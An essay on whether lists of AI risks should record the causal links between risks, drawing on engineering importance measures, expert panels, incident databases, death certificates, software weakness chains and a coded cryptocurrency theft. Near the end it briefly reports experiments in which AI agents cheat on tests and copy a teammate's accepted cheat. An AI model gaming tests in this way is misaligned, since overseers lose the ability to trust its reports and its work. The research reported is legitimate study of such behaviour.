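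Suppose a regulator can fund two of three projects. Two are automated checkers, one for medical chatbots and one for pharmacy software, and both use the same language model. There is a 50% chance that the model handles doses accurately enough, in which case each checker saves $10 million. Otherwise, neither saves anything. The third project trains pharmacists and has a separate 50% chance of saving $9 million.

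Each checker saves $5 million on average when scored alone, and the training saves $4.5 million, so both checkers rank above the training. Together, the two checkers save $10 million on average but have a 50% chance of saving nothing. One checker and the training together save $9.5 million on average, with only a 25% chance of saving nothing. A regulator who wants to avoid total failure might well accept the slightly lower average.

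A regulator who cares only about the average should still choose the two checkers. Cox's argument about diversification therefore matters most when a single failure would be very serious, as with catastrophic risks. It matters less to an organisation with hundreds of small projects, whose good and bad results will largely average out. In the chatbot example, by contrast, the benefits overlap, so choosing the wrong set lowers the average too.

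Cox recommends portfolio optimisation, which compares whole sets of projects. With 24 projects there are about 17 million possible sets, which a computer can easily search. It is harder to supply the correlations, because each of the 276 pairs of projects needs one. A causal graph can help by showing which projects depend on the same thing, as the two checkers depend on one model.

### Importance measures from engineering

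Reactor engineers face a similar problem when they decide which of a plant's parts to inspect or improve. They use importance measures, numbers that describe how much each part matters to the safety of the whole system. Politecnico di Milano's *Importance Measures* (2025), a university lecture, separates two reasons a part can matter. Its failure may contribute a lot to the present risk, or the part may do a lot to prevent accidents.

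Birnbaum importance compares the system's risk when a part has failed with the risk when it is working:

Birnbaum importance = (risk if the event happens) − (risk if it does not)

The expected cost is $50 million if a rushed release happens and $14 million if it doesn't, so the importance of rushed release is the difference, $36 million. For fraud, the difference is the full $100 million. By this measure fraud matters almost three times as much, because lowering its probability by one percentage point reduces the expected cost by $1 million, compared with $0.36 million for rushed release.

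An event's Fussell-Vesely importance is the share of total risk that comes from combinations of failures that include it. Rausand, in *System Reliability Theory*, notes that writers do not always define importance measures consistently, and some use the same name for the share of risk that would disappear if the event never happened. The two definitions usually give similar results. For rushed release, both give about 44%, compared with 40% for fraud.

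| Item | Birnbaum importance | Fussell-Vesely importance | Risk achievement worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rushed release | $36 million | 44% | 2.0 |
| Fraud | $100 million | 40% | 4.6 |
| False medical advice | $100 million | 30% | 4.7 |
| Leaked health records | $100 million | 30% | 4.7 |

The Fussell-Vesely column adds up to 144% because rushed release shares its contribution with two of the harms. Fussell-Vesely importance ranks rushed release first, while Birnbaum importance ranks it last. Both rankings are valid because the measures suit different kinds of project. PTC's *Reliability Importance Analysis*, a software manual, recommends Birnbaum importance when the same effort would lower the probability of any event by the same amount. If $1 million would cut the probability of either fraud or rushed release by five percentage points, the regulator should spend it on fraud. If it would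 halve either probability, rushed release is the better choice because it is more likely.

The last column shows risk achievement worth, which is how many times larger the total risk would be if the event were certain to happen. Vesely, Davis and colleagues (1983), in *Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications*, a report for the United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission, recommend this measure for deciding which safety features most need to stay reliable. To choose what to improve, they recommend risk reduction worth, which is based on how far the risk would fall if a feature worked perfectly. For the chatbots, risk achievement worth would help a regulator decide which existing protections to keep. If every release became rushed, the expected cost would double from about $25 million to $50 million.

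The order can also depend on what counts as a failure. Reactor studies usually calculate the probability of a single event, such as damage to the core. If the regulator counts any of the three harms as a failure, and false advice and leaked records are independent except for their shared cause, the chance of at least one harm is 22.2%. Preventing rushed releases lowers it to 13.56%, and eliminating fraud lowers it to 13.57%, so the two are nearly tied. Preventing rushed releases loses its advantage because the two harms they cause often happen together, and avoiding one doesn't change this measure if the other still happens.

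If the regulator instead fears a crisis in which false advice and leaked records occur together, rushed release is clearly more important. Preventing it lowers the chance of both from 1.2% to 0.04%, while eliminating fraud doesn't change that chance. The same graph can therefore support different rankings, depending on which outcome the regulator cares about, and that choice can't be made from the graph.

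Reactor regulators have long known about these limits. In *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2000), the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards told the head of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission that the choice of measure is "somewhat arbitrary". Some plants put a part in the top category if its Fussell-Vesely importance was above 0.1 or its risk achievement worth was above 100, while others used different thresholds. The committee did not know how these choices related to the risk of an accident. It also said that a group of parts can matter even when no single part does, as with the two causes that were each enough alone to produce the injury.

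The committee preferred to calculate how each decision would change the risk of an accident, and to use importance measures when this was too difficult. For the chatbot regulator, this means comparing the total expected cost under each set of projects, as in the earlier table. The result still depends on the quality of the model. The committee warned that leaving out fires or human error distorts the importance of everything else. If the graph lacked the arrow from rushed release to leaked records, preventing rushed releases would appear to save only $5.4 million, and fraud would again rank first.

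### When the order stays the same

Causal links often don't change which risks rank highest. When the links are weak, the direct scores determine the order. In the cascade model fitted to the World Economic Forum's 2013 risks, for example, four of the five most likely risks were also among the five that triggered the most others.

One risk may also be so large that no shared cause outranks it. If fraud in the chatbot example had a probability of 30%, eliminating it would save $30 million. Preventing rushed release would save more only if rushed release caused six harms instead of two. A funder who already knows that one risk is several times worse than the rest can probably start work on it without a graph.

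The order also stays the same if the cause is too expensive to change. If eliminating fraud costs $2 million and preventing rushed releases costs $20 million, each dollar spent on fraud saves $5, while each dollar spent on rushed releases saves 54 cents. Some organisations can't change the cause at all. A hospital can't control how quickly a chatbot company releases its products, so it has to choose which harms to address. The graph may still help the hospital plan for two harms arriving at once, but the hospital's first priority would be the same as on the list.

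It is unclear how hard it would be to slow the real race between AI developers. Saeri and colleagues note that a developer who slows down bears the competitive disadvantage, while society as a whole gets the benefit. One of their experts was more hopeful and suggested that developers could police each other through a jointly owned insurance company, but was less certain about races between countries. The panel's estimate for competitive dynamics fell by more than half with pragmatic mitigations, a larger proportional fall than for dangerous capabilities or weapons. The experts may have thought the race was relatively easy to slow, but they may also have imagined different measures, because the survey described the mitigations in only one sentence.

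The panel's figures allow a rough estimate of how strong the links would have to be for the race to come first. The estimate assumes that all kinds of catastrophe are equally bad and that eliminating one kind leaves the others unchanged. Eliminating catastrophes from dangerous capabilities, the largest risk, would remove 21.5 percentage points. The four risks in the top five other than competitive dynamics total 73.3 points, so ending the race would do as much good as eliminating catastrophes from dangerous capabilities if the race were responsible for 29% of each of the four.

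The required share is higher if the categories overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. If every weapons catastrophe were also a dangerous-capabilities catastrophe, the total would be 52.3 points and the race would have to cause 41% of it. Including the race's effects on the other 19 risks would lower the required share.

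Experts could plausibly disagree about whether the true share is above or below these figures, and the Delphi study did not include this question. In a later round, experts could rate the other 23 risks again under an additional scenario in which the race ends and nothing else changes.

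## How reliable and how costly causal links are

Asking experts how ending the race would change the other 23 risks would add 23 questions to the Delphi survey. Asking the same about every category would add 24 × 23 = 552 questions, one for each directed pair. The case against causal graphs is that they take far more work than lists, and that much of this work may produce wrong answers.

### Counting the possible links

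At five minutes a pair, one expert would need 46 hours to judge all 552 directed pairs of the 24 categories. That is a lot to ask of a volunteer, but a funded team could do it. The 1,725 entries in the MIT repository form 2,973,900 directed pairs, which would take one person about 138 years of full-time work at the same pace. These counts leave out cases where two risks might jointly cause a third. There are 6,072 such possible combinations among the 24 categories and about 2.6 billion among the 1,725 entries.

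Nobody needs to link all 1,725 entries, because many describe the same risk in different words. Even among the 24 categories, most pairs probably need little thought. Few experts would spend long on whether a data centre's carbon emissions make fraud more likely. A reasonable aim is therefore a sparse graph, with arrows between only a small share of the possible pairs.

Screening can reduce the number of links the panel has to study. For each category, every expert names up to five categories that it affects most, which gives at most 120 candidate links per expert. The panel then studies only the links that several experts named. The number of experts required matters a great deal. Szymanski and colleagues accepted a link if a single expert had named it, and their network of global risks linked 42% of all possible pairs.

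A stricter screen can lose links that matter. Suppose a hospital has two checks on doses, and either would catch every error on its own. Losing one check would cause no injuries, so experts who considered each separately would correctly see no effect, and the screen would drop both links, even though losing both checks could be disastrous. A screen can also drop small effects that add up to a large one. A panel that kept only links worth more than $1 million would drop a cause with 20 separate effects worth $0.9 million each, or $18 million in total, but keep a cause with one effect worth $5 million. A link between distant subjects, such as cybersecurity and mental health, may get no votes because nobody on the panel knows both.

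The panel can reduce these losses by adding up a cause's weak links before dropping them, and by asking about safeguards as a group when they do the same job. It should also mark the pairs it dropped without study.

### The MIT team's trial of "cause"

Slattery and colleagues tried to code the causes of risks by turning the idea of cause in Yampolskiy's taxonomy into two questions: whether a risk came from the AI system or from outside it, and whether anyone intended it. Three members of the team coded a sample of risks and found "cause" too broad, because it seemed to include intent, timing and other factors. Their answers mostly recorded the main actor in each description, such as a human or an AI, so the team renamed the category "actor". They changed it to "entity" after one of four later reviewers objected that some AI systems are tools, and that a tool, like a gun, isn't an actor.

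The trial suggests that two teams would often disagree about causes. Three colleagues on one project couldn't settle what the word covered, so separate panels might well draw different graphs. The size of the disagreement is unknown because the team reported the difficulty but not a rate of agreement. There is no rate for "entity" either, because only one person coded each risk in the final database. Two team members agreed on 21 of 23 articles when they practised deciding which to include in the review, but that is a much narrower question.

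The coders also had a vaguer task than someone drawing an arrow. "What caused this risk?" can have many correct answers. If a chatbot gives a wrong dose, the causes can include its training data, rushed testing and a competitor's release date. Someone drawing an arrow answers a narrower question, such as "Would longer testing make wrong doses less likely?" That question specifies the cause, the effect and the change to imagine, so two people who answer differently are at least disagreeing about the same thing. The trial is a good reason not to add a "cause" column to a list, but a weaker reason not to draw arrows.

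### Links from expert judgement

Expert judgement is the only source that could cover all 552 pairs soon. Its main weakness is that when most pairs have no link, even a low error rate can make many of the reported links false. Suppose 50 pairs have a real link and a panel judges each pair correctly 90% of the time. The panel would find 45 of the real links but would also report about 50 false ones among the other 502 pairs, so more than half of the links it reported would be false.

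If a second panel's mistakes were independent of the first's, keeping only the arrows that both panels drew would leave about 40 real links and 5 false ones. But experts who have read the same papers may share the same mistaken beliefs, much as Knight and Leveson's programmers made mistakes on the same parts of a problem. If the two panels made identical mistakes, comparing them would remove none of the false arrows. A cheap way to test for shared mistakes would be to give the same questions to panels from different fields and publish how many arrows they share.

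### Links from incident records

Records of real incidents depend less on what experts can imagine. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, has an *MIT* page with machine-generated labels for 988 incidents, based on the MIT taxonomies. The five largest domains account for 948 of them, which leaves at most 40 for the other two, one of which contains competitive dynamics and governance failure. Only 22 incidents, or about 2%, are labeled "pre-deployment", compared with 13% of the coded entries in the MIT repository. The database therefore has many reports of fraud and system failures, but little about the races or rushed testing that may have led to them.

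MIT's incident tracker rates the same database's incidents for 13 types of harm. One incident can involve several types, so the tracker could show which harms occur together. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Harm Taxonomy* page lists the tracker's limits. People submit reports voluntarily, which biases the sample. A language model rates the incidents, and although it agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, some of its ratings will be wrong. The tracker also misses diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses from automation. A graph based on the tracker would therefore have few or no arrows to unemployment, even if half the other risks contributed to it.

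A larger dataset doesn't remove these problems. *RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye et al., 2026) describes using software to reduce 683 million records, mostly news articles, to 264,776 reports of specific events, grouped into 54,386 incidents. Each incident has labels for its domain, entity, intent, timing and level of risk, but no label links one harm to another. The software also extracts each event's cause, process and result from the text. These fields are closer to a causal chain, but they contain a journalist's account of a single event.

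The labels are uncertain. Zhang and colleagues had two experts check each of 2,285 incidents, and the experts' agreement was 0.74 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model had suggested labels beforehand, which may have raised their agreement. The model that labelled the full dataset chose the correct risk level in 54% of test cases. For subdomains it scored 0.58, on a scale where 1 means finding every correct label and adding no wrong ones. An analyst looking for pairs of harms needs both labels to be right. If each were independently right 60% of the time, both would be right 36% of the time.

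Grouping the reports also showed how quickly errors can spread along links. Zhang and colleagues first merged reports in chains, so that if one report matched a second and the second matched a third, all three became one incident. This produced a single "incident" of more than 260,000 reports. They solved the problem by requiring every report in a group to match every other. A match only means that two reports describe the same event, not that one event caused another. But following long chains of arrows through a causal graph carries a similar danger, because a few false arrows can make almost every risk appear to lead to every other.

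### How selective reporting creates a false link

News coverage can make two unrelated harms look connected. Suppose that among 10,000 chatbots, 10% give dangerous advice and 10% leak health records, independently of each other. Suppose also that journalists report half the chatbots that do both, because those make a better story, but only 2% of those that do just one.

| | Real cases | Reported cases |
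|---|---|---|
| Dangerous advice and a leak | 100 | 50 |
| Dangerous advice only | 900 | 18 |
| Leak only | 900 | 18 |
| Neither | 8,100 | 0 |

In reality, 10% of the chatbots leak records, whether or not they give dangerous advice. Among the reported cases, however, 50 of the 68 with dangerous advice (74%) also involve a leak. An analyst who compared this with the 10% rate for all chatbots might conclude that dangerous advice makes leaks seven times as likely.

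Selective reporting can also create the opposite error, making dangerous advice appear to prevent leaks. If journalists reported a tenth of all faulty chatbots, whatever the fault, the database would contain 10 cases with both faults, 90 with only dangerous advice and 90 with only leaks. Leaks would then appear in 10% of the cases with dangerous advice and in every case without it, because chatbots with neither fault never enter the database.

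A bigger database built from the same kind of reporting would reproduce both errors. Correcting them requires data on chatbots that caused no harm, or at least an estimate of how likely each kind of incident is to be reported. The order of news reports can't establish the direction of a causal link either because, as Zhang and colleagues warn, a publication date may belong to a follow-up or later commentary.

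Incident records are more useful when an investigator has traced how one failure led to another. One such case can justify an arrow in a causal graph, but it doesn't show how often the first failure leads to the second.

Controlled experiments are the best evidence for the direction of a causal link and can also measure its strength, but their results apply to particular models and settings, and they can't test some causes, such as an arms race between countries. Experiments will probably support arrows between failures of AI systems long before they support any between unemployment, inequality and political power. A graph should therefore record the evidence for each arrow, so that a funder can delete the arrows based only on opinion and see whether the priorities change.

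### The dispute over symptom networks

Psychiatric researchers have already argued about whether networks like these are reliable, and they had far more data. Some treat depression as a set of symptoms that cause each other instead of as one illness that causes them all. On this view, insomnia leads to fatigue, and fatigue leads to poor concentration. They estimate the links from surveys, and some hope that the most connected symptom will be the best one to treat. Ranking AI risks by their position in a causal graph relies on the same idea.

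*Evidence that psychopathology symptom networks have limited replicability* (Forbes, Wright and colleagues, 2017) compared networks of depression and anxiety symptoms from two similar surveys of 9,282 and 8,841 people. Networks of simple correlations were stable, but three other kinds, which try to separate direct links from indirect ones, were not. Only 13–21% of the links in these three kinds were consistent, and 44% of the symptoms came out as the "most influential" on at least one measure. Forbes and colleagues thought errors in measuring individual symptoms were a likely reason.

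Borsboom and colleagues (2017) analysed the same data with the same methods in *False alarm* and got the opposite result. Every kind of network replicated very well. They argued that Forbes and colleagues had carried out some of the methods inaccurately and had wrongly expected different kinds of network to match each other. They also pointed out that interviewers skipped some questions depending on earlier answers, which strongly distorted the correlations between symptoms. As with the news reports, how people collected the data affected which links appeared in it. Forbes, Wright and colleagues replied in *Further evidence that psychopathology networks have limited replicability and utility* that newer research had confirmed their original conclusion.

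Part of this dispute is about what should count as replication, so more data alone wouldn't end it. *Statistical Evidence in Psychological Networks* (2026) later examined how much evidence supports each link, reanalysing 293 networks from 126 papers. Fewer than 20% of the possible links had strong evidence either for or against them, and for a third the evidence was inconclusive. The evidence was stronger in networks based on larger samples. A link with weak evidence may still be real, but the weakness is a reason not to base a treatment on it.

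AI risk graphs rest on weaker data than psychiatric networks do. Psychiatric researchers can ask thousands of people the same questions about symptoms those people actually have, while a panel on AI risk gives opinions about events that may never have happened. The dispute still suggests some precautions. Analysts can fix their method in advance and repeat it with a second panel, so that any difference between the two graphs can't come from the method. They should be especially careful with rankings by number of connections, which were among the least stable results in the analysis by Forbes and colleagues. *Estimating psychological networks and their accuracy* also warns that results can depend on which variables researchers include, so AI analysts should check whether a top-ranked risk stays at the top when they split or merge the risks connected to it.

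### The UK's obesity map

In 2007 the UK government's Foresight programme published a causal graph of obesity with 108 variables, which allows 11,556 possible directed links. Vandenbroeck, Goossens and Clemens report in *Tackling Obesities* that they built it in workshops and relied mainly on academic experts to choose the variables. Each arrow shows whether an increase in one variable raises or lowers another. In one feedback loop, people want convenient food, manufacturers supply it, cooking skills decline, and people want still more convenience.

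Vandenbroeck and colleagues used the map to shortlist four variables that had many arrows and connected directly to its central loops: people's mixed feelings about lifestyle choices, the force of dietary habits, physical activity, and appetite control in the brain. They drew no quantitative conclusions, because many of the variables were hard to measure, and they warned that the map could not predict future obesity. They also left out existing and planned policies to avoid narrowing the choice of new ones, so the map couldn't show a policy's side effects.

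Users took the general message and mostly ignored the detail. In *Dusting off Foresight's obesity report*, written ten years after the project, Jebb (2017), one of its contributors, credits the map with a more balanced view of individual choice and the environment. But Jebb admits that some people derided its complexity and that scientists and policymakers still tend to focus on single initiatives. Jebb thinks the project's "most tangible impact" may have been a separate economic model, which public bodies used to study health effects and the cost-effectiveness of interventions. *Causal narratives in public health* is harsher, arguing that policymakers mostly avoided the complexity and continued to encourage healthier choices and responsible behaviour by food companies.

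*A Community Based Systems Diagram of Obesity Causes* describes a map made by community members. It was about as complex as the Foresight map but included water quality and subsidies for sports programmes, neither of which the Foresight map addresses directly. Both maps could be right about their own places, but anyone setting priorities from one would miss causes that appear in the other. At a workshop described in *We Need to Talk About Complexity in Health Research*, some researchers found the Foresight map too abstract and simplistic, while others thought it useful for communication.

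Obesity in England rose more slowly than projected, and by 2017 the estimates for 2030 were almost 10 percentage points lower than the original ones. Jebb says it would be foolish to credit the report with this, so the map's effect on health is unknown.

For AI risk, the experience is a reason not to draw everything that might matter and expect priorities to emerge. It is a weaker reason to avoid a small graph made for a particular decision. A regulator choosing between longer testing and stronger fraud controls needs only the arrows that could change that choice, perhaps five or ten, with an estimate for each.

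### Numbers without evidence

Estimates also risk false precision. Some analysts might give each arrow an interaction multiplier, the factor by which one risk is supposed to increase another. Suppose misinformation has a multiplier of 1.8 for cyberattacks. If it applies to probability, a 60% chance of an attack becomes 108%, which is impossible. If it applies to the number of attacks or the damage from each, the analysts have to specify which. Errors also grow along a chain. Three links of 1.8 multiply the final risk by 5.8, but if the true figure for each were 1.2, the total would be only 1.7.

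A multiplier published without data or a derivation should not affect a ranking. Readers can't check it, and the decimal point makes a guess look like a measurement. In the chatbot example, such a guess could change the ranking, because the order of priorities reversed when one probability passed 0.187, and hardly any expert could tell 0.187 from 0.20.

However, the number is a multiplier, so deleting it has the same effect as setting it to 1. It is better to keep the arrow and try a range of values. Suppose the probability of each harm after a rushed release could be anywhere from 10% to 30%. Preventing rushed releases would then save between $4.8 million and $16.8 million, compared with $10 million for eliminating fraud, so the regulator should treat the order as undecided. With ten such harms instead of two, preventing rushed releases would rank first across the whole range.

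### Why law and audits favour separate categories

A legal duty has to be clear before anyone breaks it. If a law requires companies to report leaks of personal data, a company can usually tell from the event whether the duty applies. If the law covered anything that makes fraud more likely, the company and the regulator would first have to agree that the event had that effect, and the company's lawyers could dispute this every time. Slattery and colleagues argue that serious audits need objective and "legally tenable" standards for deciding when a system poses a risk, and that vague definitions lead to disagreement. A causal link that half the experts reject would not meet this standard. Zhang and colleagues advise against using RiskNet's labels for formal judgements on individual incidents, even though those labels are much simpler than causal links.

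Separate categories also make work easier to divide. An auditor can test a chatbot for leaks and sign the result without first deciding what else a leak might cause. When an incident happens, a company knows which form to fill in and which team should respond, even if the cause takes months to establish or is never found.

Incident reporting needs stable categories because regulators compare one year with the next. If reported leaks rose from 200 to 300, but officials had meanwhile moved some leaks into a new category for the effects of rushed testing, the two figures would not measure the same thing. Flat lists change too. The AI Incident Database describes the MIT taxonomy as having 23 subdomains, while the repository now has 24 and RiskNet uses 25. But adding a category affects only the incidents that move into it, whereas changing one arrow in a causal graph can alter the score of every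 risk further along the chain.

These are strong reasons to keep causal claims out of the definition of a reportable incident, but they matter less when a regulator is deciding where to send inspectors. The regulator can collect reports in fixed categories and still use causal links to choose which companies to visit first. A mistaken link would then waste some visits, but no company would face a penalty because of it.

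## How other fields attach causal links to a standard list

Doctors, software engineers and disaster agencies mostly use both fixed categories and causal detail. Each field keeps a standard list that changes slowly, and it stores causal links in separate records that refer to the list's entries. People can then dispute or correct a link without changing the list.

### Death certificates

Most countries classify causes of death with the World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases (ICD), a list of thousands of coded conditions. The doctor who certifies a death supplies the causal links. In Part 1 of the international death certificate form, the doctor writes the condition that led directly to death on the top line, its cause on the line below, and so on down to the condition that started the sequence. Part 2 is for conditions that contributed to the death but were not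 part of the sequence.

Suppose that the child in the chatbot example had died of the overdose. The certificate might look like this:

| Line | Condition |
|---|---|
| 1a | Swelling of the brain |
| 1b, the cause of 1a | Acute liver failure |
| 1c, the cause of 1b | Accidental paracetamol poisoning |
| 2 | Malnutrition |

Coders find the ICD code for each condition and then select one underlying cause, which is roughly whatever started the sequence. They begin with the lowest line of Part 1 and check that it could have caused everything above it. Poisoning can cause liver failure, and liver failure can make the brain swell, so the underlying cause is accidental poisoning. If the doctor had written the three lines in reverse order, the lowest line would be brain swelling, which can't cause a poisoning. The coders would then apply another rule and select the condition written first, which is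 again the poisoning. In many countries, software does much of this work, using tables of which conditions can cause which others.

The system therefore has a list of conditions, a sequence for each death, and a table of possible causal links. Each death has one underlying cause, so the totals add up to the number of deaths, but researchers can still look up the other conditions.

The rules can't restore a cause that the doctor left out. If the certificate listed only "liver failure", the child would be counted among deaths from liver disease. Mistakes like this are common. McGivern and colleagues, in *Death Certification Errors and the Effect on Mortality Statistics* (2017), compared 601 certificates from Vermont with new ones based on the patients' medical records. About half of the originals had major errors, and the code for the underlying cause changed in more than half. One state's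 figures may not apply elsewhere, and some of the changes may have been between similar codes. But the people who filled in these certificates were trained, knew the form and could consult the patient's records, so someone reconstructing an AI incident from news reports would probably do worse.

The child's certificate also stops at the poisoning, because the ICD has no code for false advice from a chatbot or for rushed testing. To trace a sequence back to such causes, a list for AI would need entries for risk sources and mechanisms as well as harms. The Eticas taxonomy already separates these. A regulator would also need a form with ordered lines, investigators who can fill it in, and a rule for choosing which category to count in the annual totals.

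### Chains of software weaknesses

The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the research organisation MITRE maintains, is a public list of the kinds of mistakes that can make software or hardware vulnerable. Separate relations connect its entries. One of these is "CanPrecede", which in MITRE's *Chains and Composites* means that one weakness can directly create the conditions for another.

A few sequences are so common that they have their own numbers. MITRE's *CWE-680* describes one in which an integer overflow (CWE-190) leads to a memory error (CWE-119). In its example, a program reserves memory for a table of images by multiplying the number of images by the size of each, 10 kilobytes. Computers often store whole numbers in a fixed amount of space, and a result that is too large wraps round to a small one. A table of 429,497 images needs 4,294,970,000 bytes, but if numbers wrap at 4,294,967,296,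 the program reserves only 2,704. Even the first image doesn't fit, so the program overwrites memory that it uses for other things. It may then crash, or an attacker may be able to run code on the machine.

A developer could break this chain by checking the multiplication or by checking each write. But tools that check memory while a program runs report only the memory error, so the developer may not learn about the multiplication. MITRE also notes that two scanners can report different parts of the same chain and both be correct. Two AI auditors could do the same if one filed an incident under insufficient testing and the other under false medical advice. A recorded link would show that they may have found the same problem.

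MITRE discourages labelling real vulnerabilities with CWE-680, which is a chain of weaknesses, and suggests labelling each weakness in the chain instead. This keeps the counts of individual weaknesses comparable. It also keeps the list short, since only three chains have their own CWE numbers, while nearly 90 weaknesses have at least one CanPrecede link to another.

CWE also has "composites", which occur only when several weaknesses are present at the same time. One composite, which lets an attacker redirect a program to the wrong file, depends on predictable file names, loose permissions and bad timing. Removing any one of these prevents it. An AI catalogue could use the same relation for an injury that occurs only when a dose is wrong, a parent trusts it and there is no pharmacist to ask.

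These links are unweighted. At least eleven weaknesses can precede the memory error in CWE-680, but the links don't show which causes it most often. The links also need upkeep. The introduction to MITRE's page on chains misnumbers the overflow chain as CWE-690, which is a different chain, and one composite still includes a component that MITRE has withdrawn.

Of the three fields, software security has the design that would be easiest to copy. IBM's AI Atlas Nexus already has data fields for matching risks, so it would need only one more, listing the risks that an entry can precede, and someone to review proposed links. CWE itself now has a link about generative AI, from insecure settings for a model's output to software that doesn't work as specified.

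### Natural hazards

Earthquakes cause landslides, and landslides can block rivers and cause floods. Gill and Malamud (2012), in *Reviewing and visualising interaction relationships for natural hazards*, warned that assessing one hazard at a time can underestimate the overall risk because it leaves out these effects. Their full study, *Reviewing and visualizing the interactions of natural hazards* (2014), covered 21 hazards in six groups, including geophysical, atmospheric and space hazards. They searched scientific papers and other reports and found 90 interactions in which one hazard triggers another or makes it more likely. They sorted these into three levels by how well information about the first hazard helps to characterise the second.

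The 21 hazards form 420 directed pairs, and the matrix links about a fifth of them. In Szymanski and colleagues' network of global risks, where a single expert's vote created a link, the share was 42%. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because floods and landslides are better understood than fiscal imbalances. But requiring published evidence for each link probably does keep a matrix sparser, and it lets readers check the evidence.

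Gill and Malamud (2016), in *Hazard interactions and interaction networks*, distinguish three relationships between hazards. An earthquake can trigger a landslide directly. A wildfire can make a landslide more likely by killing the plants that hold the soil in place, although it may still take heavy rain to start one. The third relationship, catalysis or impedance, is when something else makes it easier or harder for one hazard to trigger another. A taxonomy of AI risks needs this third type too. In the experiments by Jose and Stastny, for example, the training instructions determined whether cheating on tests led to wider misconduct.

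Some causal links matter only in certain settings. *Construction of regional multi-hazard interaction frameworks* (Gill et al., 2020) sets out how to select the hazards and interactions relevant to a region. An inland region can ignore tsunamis, and a hospital assessing AI risks could similarly leave out links that apply only to banks.

The United Nations has a much longer list of hazards, the Hazard Information Profiles. The UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) and the International Science Council began revising it in 2023, and UNDRR's *Hazard definition and classification review* (2025) credits 330 authors and reviewers from more than 150 organisations. The revised list has 281 hazards in eight types. Each hazard has a profile with standard information, and UNDRR's *Hazard Information Profiles (HIPs)* (2025) describes a new section on the "multi-hazard context".

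The International Science Council's *UNDRR-ISC Hazard Information Profiles 2025 update* (2025) includes a diagram of cascading relationships between hazards. It states that the diagram is not comprehensive, and that text on each hazard's drivers and impacts completes it where information is available. The revision also added identifiers and coding meant to let software use the profiles. The 281 hazards form 78,680 directed pairs, and unsurprisingly nobody tried to judge them all. A missing arrow could therefore mean either that experts ruled the link out or that nobody assessed it.

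The closest equivalent for AI would be a literature review of the 24 MIT subdomains that cites at least one published source for every causal link. Reviewers could start with the causal claims already in the subdomain definitions.

### One theft, coded twice

On 29 October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance. This incident could plausibly fit at least three subdomains of the MIT taxonomy: weapons and cyberattacks, fraud, and the security vulnerabilities of AI systems. A coder who could choose only one might well choose weapons and cyberattacks and add the labels "human", "intentional" and "post-deployment".

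This record is quick to make, and a regulator can use it to compare the number of cyberattacks from year to year. But its labels don't show that the AI tool belonged to the victim, and they would also fit a case where the attacker used a chatbot to write malware. The record also omits the size of the loss. The MIT AI Risk Repository's incident tracker would partly fill this gap by rating the financial harm on a five-level scale.

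Labels for the parties involved can also be misleading. The AI Incident Database's *AI agent systems* page lists the government of North Korea as a deployer in this incident, but the tool was Binance's own. The FBI has blamed a North Korean group, but North Korea denies involvement.

Analysts can instead code the theft as a sequence of three categories, using Binance's account as reported in The Straits Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in US$6.3 billion attack* (2026) and Constantin's *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (2026).

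| Date | Category | Reported facts |
|---|---|---|
| September | Deception of staff | An engineer looking for a new job had several interviews with a fictitious company, then downloaded a coding test that contained malware. |
| 20 October | Hijacked AI tool | The attackers used the engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take control of two wallet developers' systems. |
| 29 October | Financial loss | The attackers used one developer's computer and the other's stolen credentials to run a malicious script, and took about $6.3 billion. |

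There are several places to intervene in this sequence. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, recommends running unfamiliar code only on a disposable virtual machine, a simulated computer that can be deleted afterwards. This would address the first step. Binance could also restrict what its AI tool can access, or limit how much money one script can move.

The AI tool's importance is less clear. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Segal calls the use of the victim's own AI the only new element and says of the other steps, "None of it required a model." Neither Constantin nor The Straits Times explains what the tool did. The attackers might have reached the two developers by another route, in which case securing the tool would only have delayed them. The sequence shows the order of events, but not that each step was necessary for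 the next.

The three lines also leave out much of the incident. In June, another engineer downloaded a developer tool that hackers had tampered with. Binance replaced the computer and reset the credentials, but by then the attackers had learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. If that information helped them choose their next target, the sequence should start in June.

The table also omits why the loss grew so large. The attackers took 233 million units of the cryptocurrency XRP in four minutes, but The Straits Times reports that the last unauthorised transfer came nearly four hours after the first. Suspending withdrawals didn't stop every transfer, and Binance had to build new procedures to revoke the attackers' permissions. A fuller record would include slow revocation as a second cause of the financial loss and note that about $2.85 billion of the stolen assets had been frozen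 or intercepted by 3 November.

Segal suggests another possible link. An employee who suspects that a job interview was fake has a reason to keep quiet, since reporting it means admitting to looking for another job. Segal has no evidence that this happened at Binance, so it doesn't belong in the record of this theft, but an investigator could ask about it in a future case.

Under the rule for death certificates, the underlying cause in the three-line sequence would be deception of staff. Statistics that counted only underlying causes would then omit the AI tool. That may be right for a regulator deciding what to teach bank employees, but it is a poor result for a regulator of AI. An AI incident record should therefore keep every step, whichever one is counted in the annual totals.

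### The fields of a link

A link needs a minimum of about six fields for other people to check and reuse it. The table shows these fields for one link from the Binance theft and one from Vaid's experiments on cheating by AI agents.

| Field | Binance theft | Vaid's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | From deception of staff to hijacked AI tool | From an accepted cheat in a team's record to cheating by other agents |
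| Mechanism | Malware in a coding test gave the attackers an engineer's computer, which they used together with the tool | Agents copy code that a teammate got accepted |
| Kind of evidence | One investigation, by the company attacked | Controlled experiment |
| Strength | Unknown | In one model, cheating rose from 44% to 96% |
| Conditions | The engineer ran outside code on a computer that could give attackers a way into company systems | A programming problem with one faulty test that every honest solution fails |
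| Date | September to October 2026 | 2026 |

Stating the mechanism makes a link easier to dispute. Someone who thinks the tool was irrelevant can say which part of the account is wrong, rather than only accept or reject a bare arrow.

The kind of evidence behind a link matters because links that look alike can have very different support. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Mitigations* page lists 2,206 proposed safety measures from 47 frameworks, each coded to the risk it addresses. This database is an existing example in AI of storing links outside the risk list. It covers what the literature proposes but doesn't show how effective the measures are, so an entry's evidence would be "proposed in a framework" and its strength would be "unknown".

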